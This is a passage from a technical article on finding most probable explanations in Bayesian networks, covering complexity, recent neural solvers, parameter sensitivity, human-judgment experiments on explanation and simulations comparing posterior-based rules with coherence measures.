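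| Is this world the MPE? | co-NP-complete | A better world quickly proves that the answer is no, but a yes has no such quick proof in general |
| Does some world have a posterior above $q$? | PP-complete | The answer depends on a sum over exponentially many worlds |
| Does some setting of the targets have a posterior above $q$? | NP^PP-complete | There may be exponentially many candidates, and checking each one requires such a sum |

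The posterior question is harder than the prior question because answering it requires dividing by the probability of the observations. A program can skip this step when it only has to find the MPE, so it may find the most probable explanation of a fault but be unable to calculate whether that explanation's probability is 60% or 0.6%.

These are worst cases, and many networks are much easier. The difficulty depends mostly on a network's *treewidth*, which roughly measures how many variables a program has to consider together. A chain has a treewidth of 1, and a densely connected network has a high one. The time needed to find the MPE grows exponentially with the treewidth but only in proportion to the number of variables, so large networks with low treewidth are manageable.

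The MPE is also easy to find if it is very probable. Kwisthout cites an algorithm that decides whether any world has a probability above $q$ in time proportional to the number of variables multiplied by

$$2^{\log q/\log(1-q)}.$$

This factor is 2 for $q=0.5$ and about 4 million for $q=0.1$. The device's MPE has a probability of roughly 0.006, for which the factor is about $2^{850}$. Finding this MPE is still easy, because the device's parts are independent and a program can deal with each one separately.

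Neither property is enough for the partial MAP. *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations* proves that the problem is NP-complete even in polytrees, which are networks with at most one path between any two variables. It becomes manageable if the best answer is very probable and either the treewidth or the number of variables to sum out is also small.

### Why settling for a good explanation doesn't help

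In general, finding a fairly good explanation is not much easier than finding the best one. Any logical formula can be written as a network in which the observation is that the formula is true. Every world in which the formula is false then has probability zero, and every other world has a positive probability. A program that could always find a world with at least a thousandth of the highest probability would therefore find a way to make the formula true whenever one exists, which is an NP-complete problem. So no fast algorithm can guarantee an answer within any fixed factor of the best unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem with quickly checkable solutions is also quick to solve.

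Kwisthout uses this result against a common argument in cognitive science that people must approximate most probable explanations because they can't compute them exactly. Approximation alone doesn't make the problem tractable. Defenders of the argument would also have to show that the problems people face have helpful structure, such as low treewidth or one explanation that stands out.

An explanation that is almost as probable as the best one may also have little in common with it. In the four-gate circuit, the two most probable settings differ on three of the four gates.

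### Solvers from 2025 and 2026

Programs without guarantees can still do well in practice. Several recent ones are for people who run many queries on the same probabilistic network, which makes it worthwhile to train a neural network on solved cases first. *Learning to Condition* (2025) trains a neural network to give each possible value of each variable two scores. The first estimates how likely the value is to be part of a best explanation, and the second estimates how much work fixing that value immediately would save.

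Malhotra, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Guide Local Search for MPE Inference in Probabilistic Graphical Models*, improve a method called local search. It starts from a random world and repeatedly changes the one variable that raises the probability most. This often gets stuck at a world that no single change can improve, although much better worlds exist. Their neural network instead estimates which changes would bring the world closer to a near-optimal solution, and the program combines this estimate with the immediate gain. The estimate needn't be very accurate. If each step moves closer with probability $\alpha>1/2$, the expected number of steps from a world that differs in $d$ variables is at most

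$$\frac{d}{2\alpha-1}.$$

With 100 wrong variables and $\alpha=0.6$, for example, that is 500 steps.

They tested the method on 25 networks with high treewidth and up to 6,400 variables, using 100 new queries for each. After 4,000 steps, the worlds it had found were more probable on average than those found by plain local search in 23 networks. Against a stronger method that penalises the search for getting stuck in the same places, it was ahead in 24 networks after 500 steps but only 18 after 4,000. In one medical network, it led by 82% after 500 steps but trailed by 1.2% by the end. The main benefit is therefore faster progress in the early steps, though this may not save time, because the neural network also has to run at each step.

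These percentages refer to the natural logarithm of the probability, so a small improvement can make a world much more probable. If the logarithm is −1,000, a 1% improvement raises it to −990, which makes the world about 22,000 times as probable.

Unlike local search, *branch and bound* can show that its answer is the best. It fixes variables one by one, and at each step calculates an upper limit on the probability of any world that completes the choices so far. If the limit is below the probability of the best world found so far, the program abandons that branch. Tight limits save a lot of searching but can take minutes to compute. In *Learning to Bound*, Vyas, Dong and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to predict them in milliseconds.

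They used 30 networks from solver competitions and reported detailed results for six Bayesian networks. In those six, the limits from a standard method were on average 30% to 45% away from the true value, again in logarithms. The predicted limits were 5% to 20% away when the target was for 99.9% of them to be valid. In grid-shaped networks, the standard method was more accurate but much slower.

If a predicted limit is too low, the program can discard the best explanation, so Vyas and colleagues add a safety margin. Without it, only 47% of the limits in one network were valid. Even with the margin set to a 95% target, just 17% and 33% of the limits were valid in two large grids. Vyas and colleagues describe the 17% as an expected edge case, but a 95% target should let only about 5% of limits fail. A more likely cause is a correction that stops the limits from rising as the search goes deeper,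 which they acknowledge makes some limits invalid. A stricter target raised the share of valid limits to about 100% in both grids.

After ten minutes on the hardest networks, searches with the new limits had found explanations up to 6% better than searches with standard limits, which take little computation. After one minute, though, some of the explanations found with the new limits were far worse. The guarantee applies to each limit separately, not to a whole search. If a search passes through 1,000 limits that are each valid with probability 0.999, and failures are independent, all of them are valid only 37% of the time. For the same reason, the device's 100 parts are almost never all sound, even though each one probably is.

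For the partial MAP, *Probably Approximately Correct Maximum A Posteriori Inference* gives a method that attaches a certificate to the answer, stating how close to the best it is and with what confidence. The certificate is valid whenever the user stops the program. The method can also certify or improve answers from other solvers. It doesn't remove the worst-case difficulty, so on a hard problem with little time the certificate may guarantee very little.

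### When a small change in one number changes the answer

Even an exact answer depends on the probabilities in the model, and many of those are estimates. In Poole and Provan's four-gate circuit, lowering the prior for C from 0.15 to 0.12 changes the MPE from "only B and C" to "only A".

To find the tipping point, write $c$ for the prior that C is shorted and set the two worlds' priors equal:

$$\underbrace{0.984\times0.1\times c\times0.9}_{\text{only B and C}}=\underbrace{0.016\times0.9\times(1-c)\times0.9}_{\text{only A}}.$$

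This gives $0.08856\,c=0.01296\,(1-c)$, so $c=0.128$. The same calculation for the other gates shows how little room there is.

| Gate | Prior in the model | "Only B and C" stays first while the prior is | Otherwise the MPE is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.016 | below 0.019 | only A |
| B | 0.10 | above 0.084 | only A |
| C | 0.15 | above 0.128 | only A |
| D | 0.10 | below 0.15 | only B and D |

When the prior for C drops to 0.12, the MPE changes the state it assigns to three of the four gates. The posteriors of the individual gates hardly change. A goes from 0.41 to 0.44, B from 0.63 to 0.61, and C from 0.44 to 0.38. B is still more likely shorted than not, although the new MPE labels it sound. An engineer who saw only the MPE would think that the diagnosis had changed completely.

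Chan and Darwiche (2012), in *On the Robustness of Most Probable Explanations*, show how to find such tipping points for every number in a network. They distinguish the identity of the MPE, meaning which world it is, from its probability. If a parameter $\theta$ could change by itself, the worlds that fit the observations would fall into two groups. The probability of a world in one group includes $\theta$ as a factor, so the best world there has probability $r\theta$ for some constant $r$. The other group doesn't involve $\theta$, and its best world has a constant probability $k$. The probability of the MPE is therefore

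$$\max(r\theta,\;k),$$

and its identity changes only at $\theta=k/r$. In reality, raising one entry in a probability table lowers another, as with $c$ and $1-c$ above, so there is a third group to compare.

Their smallest example has two variables. A is true with probability 0.5. B is false with probability 0.8 if A is true and 0.4 if A is false. With no observations, the MPE is "A true, B false", at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. The most probable world with A false is "A false, B true", at 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. If the 0.8 changes to anything between 0.6 and 1, the MPE stays the same, although its probability varies between 0.30 and 0.50.

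Chan and Darwiche also use the method to find mistakes in a model. In a network for diagnosing a car, the dashboard and lights pass their tests and the engine fails its test, yet the MPE is that every component works. Their program found nine changes to single parameters that would each produce a different MPE, and they considered three of them sensible. One was to reduce the probability that a working engine fails the test from 0.09 to at most 0.0285. Another was to reduce the probability that the engine works, given a working battery and ignition, from 0.97 to at most 0.9108. A mechanic can judge whether either number was wrong. Finding all such changes takes about as long as finding the MPE by elimination, so a program could report them with every answer.

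The analysis covers a change in only one place at a time, but several changes that are harmless alone can together switch the MPE. In the circuit, neither lowering the prior for C to 0.14 nor raising the prior for A to 0.018 changes the MPE alone, but doing both switches it to "only A". The analysis also takes the variables and their values as fixed, so it can't detect the kind of reversal that the hiking trails caused.

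A robust MPE isn't necessarily probable either. In the device, "nothing is faulty" stays the MPE until some part is more likely to be faulty than not. If every part's probability of being faulty rose from 5% to 49%, the MPE would still be that nothing is faulty, even though the expected number of faults would be 49.

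## Tests against human judgment and against the truth

Yuan and colleagues and Nielsen and colleagues both defended their methods partly by appealing to intuition, but their intuitions conflict. Michael Pacer and colleagues therefore asked people outside the field for their judgments in *Evaluating computational models of explanation using human judgments*. The study used one network that each of the two earlier groups had chosen to support its own method.

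One is the four-gate circuit with perfect connections. The other uses the drug trial's numbers under new names: carrying a risk gene replaces being a man, vaccination replaces taking the drug, and catching a disease replaces recovery. The MPE for someone with the disease is therefore a vaccinated carrier, even though the vaccine lowers everyone's risk.

Participants read about one network, presented as a story about either alien diseases or lake ecology. In the alien version of the circuit, a fever occurs only when two proteins are both present. Disease A produces both proteins, B produces one, and C and D each produce the other. The text gave the number of aliens out of 1,000 with each disease, and these numbers stayed visible.

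### Writing the best explanation

In the first experiment, people wrote down the single best explanation, which could include several causes but not the word "or". The researchers recruited 188 people online and analysed the answers of 109. They excluded the others, most of them for failing a reading check.

For the disease network, 73% of participants named the gene together with the lack of a vaccine. This combination ranks only third of four by posterior probability, but it makes the disease most probable, so the causal explanation tree ranks it first. The result is good evidence that people don't simply report the MPE when asked for an explanation. It doesn't show that they knowingly preferred an improbable answer, because nobody asked them how probable they thought it was.

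For the circuit, 43% of people named B and C, and 40% named A, a difference of probably only one or two people. Those answers match the faults in the two most probable worlds, "only B and C" and "only A", so people's answers were close to the MPE with the sound gates left out.

Pacer and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between each method's scores for the explanations and how often people gave them. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings match perfectly, and 0 means they have no relation.

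| Method | Circuit | Disease network |
|---|---|---|
| MPE | −0.06 | 0.32 |
| Explanation tree (posterior of a partial explanation) | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Most relevant explanation | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Causal explanation tree | 0.22 | 0.93 |

The last two correlations are statistically significant for the disease network (p = 0.017 and 0.003) but only marginal for the circuit (p = 0.074 and 0.055). Low correlations are unsurprising for the circuit because it has 80 possible explanations and 83% of people gave one of two. Most of the 80 must therefore tie for last place, a pattern no method could match closely.

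The figures for the trees come from applying their formulas to every explanation, including those the trees never reach. When the researchers counted only explanations that the causal tree reaches, its correlations fell to 0.06 and 0.77. A tree that starts with A can't contain both "A" and "B and C" as separate answers, so however it grows, it leaves out the answers of at least 40% of participants.

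### Rating explanations that someone else wrote

People might miss a good explanation because it is hard to think of, so participants in the second experiment used a slider to rate listed explanations from very bad to very good. The list had thirteen explanations for the circuit and six for the disease network, taken from the earlier answers and from the explanations the methods ranked highest. The analysis covered 165 people, 92 of whom rated explanations for the circuit.

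The measure of agreement compares a method's top choice with a person's, then their top two choices, and so on down the list. At each step it counts the explanations in common and divides by the length of the full list. The score is the sum of these fractions, which is at most 7 for the circuit and 3.5 for the disease network. The last two rows below follow from the paper's scoring rule but do not appear in the paper.

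| Method | Circuit (maximum 7) | Disease network (maximum 3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| MPE | 5.26 | 2.64 |
| Explanation tree | 4.99 | 2.55 |
| Most relevant explanation | 5.43 | 2.96 |
| Causal explanation tree | 5.60 | 3.00 |
| Random order | 4.85 | 2.53 |
| All explanations tied | 5.38 | 2.50 |

The order of the methods is similar to that in the first experiment, but the circuit scores mean very little. The rule gives tied explanations their average rank, so if all thirteen tie, each has rank 7 and the match is perfect from the seventh step on. A method that rated every explanation equally good would therefore score 5.38, more than the MPE and almost as much as the most relevant explanation.

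Ties greatly affect these results. The researchers used the MPE to rank only complete worlds, so it covered just two of the thirteen circuit explanations and the other eleven tied for last. Under the causal score, every explanation that guarantees the effect ties for first, so "A is shorted" ranks the same as "all four gates are shorted". These ties partly explain the causal score's lead on the circuit.

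The disease network gives much better evidence. The two leading methods score well above both baselines there, and the first experiment supports the same conclusion. But the disease network is a single small network with two causes, and it was already known to favour the causal method. Together, the experiments support the claim that people want causes that make the fact being explained more probable, but they don't show which formula describes this best.

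### Simplicity and probability

None of these methods favors simplicity directly, though other experiments had found that people value it. *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (Lombrozo, 2007) described an alien with two symptoms. One disease causes both, and two other diseases each cause one. When students had no information about how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation.

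A second experiment gave 144 students these frequencies, with eight different sets of numbers. Fewer students chose the single disease as it became less probable, but simplicity still influenced their choices. A statistical fit suggested that they used the frequencies about correctly but started with a preference for the single disease equivalent to prior odds of about 4 to 1.

In the most extreme case, 50 of the 750 aliens had the single disease, and 610 and 620 had the other two. If the diseases are independent, having both of the others is ten times as probable as having the single one. Over a third of the 18 students in this group still chose the single disease. An MPE program would find an even larger gap in probability because it compares complete worlds. A world with only the single disease is about 290 times less probable than one with only the other two, since so few aliens are free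 of both common diseases. *The Edge of Ockham's Razor* identifies this as a case where the more complex explanation is more probable, because the causes are common and each explanation also states which causes are absent.

About half of all students in the second experiment justified their choice by saying it was more probable. Many of them therefore seem to have used simplicity to judge probability, not as a reason to ignore it. In a later experiment in the same paper, clear enough information about probability overcame the preference for simplicity.

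In *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) measured judgments of probability and satisfaction separately. Each of their two studies had 233 participants, who rated similar explanations on a 100-point scale. In the first study, participants also estimated the priors and likelihoods. Even when these estimates were taken into account, the simple explanation scored about 28 points higher on both probability and satisfaction.

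In the second study, participants saw the priors and likelihoods. The advantage of the simple explanation fell to 13 points for probability but only to 24 for satisfaction. When the stated prior was 10 percentage points higher, ratings of probability rose by 5.4 points and ratings of satisfaction by only 1.8. The likelihood had similar effects on both ratings. These results are more direct evidence than those of the circuit experiment that people distinguish a good explanation from a probable one, even when they can see the relevant numbers.

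People don't always prefer the simpler explanation. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports an experiment in which 544 adults compared a simple explanation with a complex one. They strongly preferred one cause to two when explaining two independent effects. The preference was only modest when the two causes together produced a single effect, and it reversed in a third arrangement. The circuit has the second arrangement, which may help explain why so many people chose B and C, although A is simpler and slightly more probable. *Explainable agency* (2024) also describes earlier work in which people gave higher ratings to longer explanations and to those with more causal mechanisms.

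### The chance of being right

The case for the posterior doesn't depend on what people like. Suppose a rule gives the answer $d(e)$ after each possible observation $e$. Its overall chance of being right is

$$\sum_e P(e)\,P(d(e)\mid e)\;\le\;\sum_e P(e)\,\max_h P(h\mid e).$$

Choosing the hypothesis with the highest posterior for each observation maximizes each term on the left, so no other rule can do better on average, however it ranks explanations. This proof assumes that the model's probabilities are correct, that the rule always gives an answer, and that an answer is either completely right or completely wrong.

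The best rule also depends on what counts as a right answer. If every variable must be right, the best rule is the MPE. If only a chosen set of variables must all be right, it is the partial MAP. If the goal is to get as many individual variables right as possible, the best rule is to choose the most probable value of each one separately.

These goals can conflict, as they do in the circuit. The MPE, "only B and C", is exactly right 34% of the time and gets 2.37 of the four gates right on average. "Only B" is never exactly right, because it is impossible, but it gets 2.49 gates right on average. Which answer is more accurate depends on whether we count exactly right answers or correct gates.

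The proof also doesn't establish how a listener can use the answer. In the disease network, "vaccinated carrier" is right half the time, while the answer that 73% of people gave is right 19% of the time. "Vaccinated carrier" is therefore the better guess about a patient's medical history, but someone who took it as advice about preventing the disease might wrongly avoid the vaccine.

One way to measure an explanation's usefulness is to observe what people do after hearing it. In *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026), participants navigated maps they could only partly see. A model graded explanations as bad, medium or good by how much they should help such a listener. Helpfulness ratings rose by about 18 points with each grade, and better explanations led to shorter paths. Paths were also shorter overall with an explanation than without, which suggests that even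 the weaker ones helped. The task was navigation, not diagnosis, but a similar test could compare the MPE with its rivals by giving people a repair to carry out.

### Looking for the truth with the wrong priors

Inference to the best explanation, a rule from philosophy, depends on some link between good explanations and true ones. Glass looked for this link with simulations in *Coherence, Explanation, and Hypothesis Selection*. In the simplest version, the computer picks a prior for two rival hypotheses and a likelihood for each, all at random between 0 and 1. It then uses the prior to pick the true hypothesis, and that hypothesis's likelihood to pick an outcome. Finally, it applies several rules for guessing which hypothesis is true. The computer repeats this process ten million times.

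Glass's preferred rule multiplies the likelihood by the posterior. For a given observation, this ranks hypotheses by

$$P(e\mid h)^2\,P(h),$$

which Glass calls the *product coherence measure*. For two hypotheses and one observation, we can work out the success rates exactly. The table includes a rule that Glass didn't test, which ignores the observation and picks the hypothesis with the higher prior.

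| Choose the hypothesis with the highest | Right |
|---|---|
| Posterior | 79.5% |
| Product coherence | 78.5% |
| Prior | 75.0% |
| Likelihood | 66.7% |

The posterior necessarily comes first. The likelihood, explanatory power, and Schupbach and Sprenger's measure tie for last because they rank hypotheses in the same order. With a single observation, ignoring the evidence works better than ignoring the prior. This advantage disappears as observations accumulate, because every rule that uses the evidence approaches 100% accuracy. Product coherence stays close to the posterior throughout. An earlier measure of Glass's, the probability of "$h$ and $e$" divided by that of "$h$ or $e$", does as well with one observation but is no better than the likelihood by 20.

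Glass then gave the rules incorrect priors by adding random errors to the true ones. The posterior was still the most accurate when the errors were small, and the likelihood was the most accurate when they were very large, since it doesn't use priors. Product coherence beat both when the standard deviation of the error was between about 0.25 and 0.55, which is large for a number between 0 and 1. Its advantage persisted with larger samples and with five hypotheses. When the errors followed a uniform distribution instead of a bell curve, product coherence beat the posterior only if they could be larger than about 0.4.

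Product coherence gives the same ranking as the earlier score $EP\times P(h)^{\gamma}$ with γ set to one half. It in effect counts the evidence twice, so one toss of tails counts as two. Glass's results also suggest that γ should be lower the less we trust the priors.

This result counts less against the posterior than it seems to, because the losing rule treats a noisy prior as exact. Someone who knew how large the errors tend to be could correct for them, usually by moving the stated prior towards one half. The posterior calculated from the corrected prior would again be at least as accurate as any other rule, by the same proof as before. Product coherence is a convenient rough correction for people who don't know how large the errors are.

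De Pretis, Glielmo and Landes (2025), in *Assessing inference to the best explanation posteriors*, tested measures of explanation on a model of traders in a financial market. They compared 289 settings of two parameters and simulated 10,000 price series for each. They turned the measures into probabilities, rather than only using them to pick the best setting, and checked how close the probabilities came to the truth. Probabilities based on product coherence did best in 15 of 20 scenarios, and the ordinary posterior did best in three.

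The priors were all equal, so wrong priors can't explain the difference. With equal priors, product coherence squares the likelihoods, which makes the leading hypothesis look more certain. Every method ranked the same hypothesis first, and that hypothesis was true for only one of the five parameter pairs tested. The test also favoured confident answers because it always used the observation that was most probable under the true hypothesis, whereas real evidence is often less typical. The results therefore only weakly support replacing the posterior, and they don't support choosing a different explanation.

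### Leaving questions open and doubting reports

A program can also become more accurate by declining to answer. In *Commonsense Abductive Reasoning and Metareasoning Using Knowledge from Bayesian Networks* (AAAI symposium, 2014), Eckroth and Josephson compared the MPE with the answers of a more cautious program. They generated 360 random networks with about 34 two-valued variables each. For each network, they sampled a value for every variable to serve as the truth, then gave the program reports on about half of the variables. In many runs, some of the reports were false or missing.

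The program looks for causes of each report, then for causes of those causes. It accepts an explanation only if it is plausible enough and far enough ahead of the next best. If something remains unexplained, a second process considers whether to accept a less plausible cause, withdraw an earlier belief or request more evidence. If none of these helps, the program rejects the report as false.

With a noise level of 20% and the best settings, 90% of the program's beliefs were true. It recognised 80% of the false reports but also rejected 19% of the true ones. Across the noise levels in the main comparison, its accuracy averaged 3 percentage points higher than the MPE's. With those settings, 10 points more noise lowered the MPE's accuracy by 3.5 points but the program's by only 1.3. The MPE was more accurate, however, with low thresholds for plausibility, no required lead over the runner-up,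 and either no noise or no second process.

The comparison doesn't contradict the proof about the posterior, because it breaks all of the proof's assumptions. The model used for the MPE had to treat every report as true, so it was wrong whenever there was noise. A modeller could fix this by adding a separate variable for each report, with some probability that the report is false. Eckroth and Josephson measured the percentage of individual values that were right, which isn't what the MPE maximises. They also scored their program only on what it believed, but scored the MPE on every variable.

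A program that can skip questions has a considerable advantage. In the circuit, a program that output only "D is sound" would be right 71% of the time, compared with an average of 59% for the MPE's four verdicts, but it would explain nothing. The cautious program couldn't rely on skipping alone, because it also had to find causes, and it explained 97% of the beliefs that needed explaining. Measuring how much of the 3-point gain comes from better explanations would require scoring both methods on the same variables and letting both treat the reports as possibly wrong.
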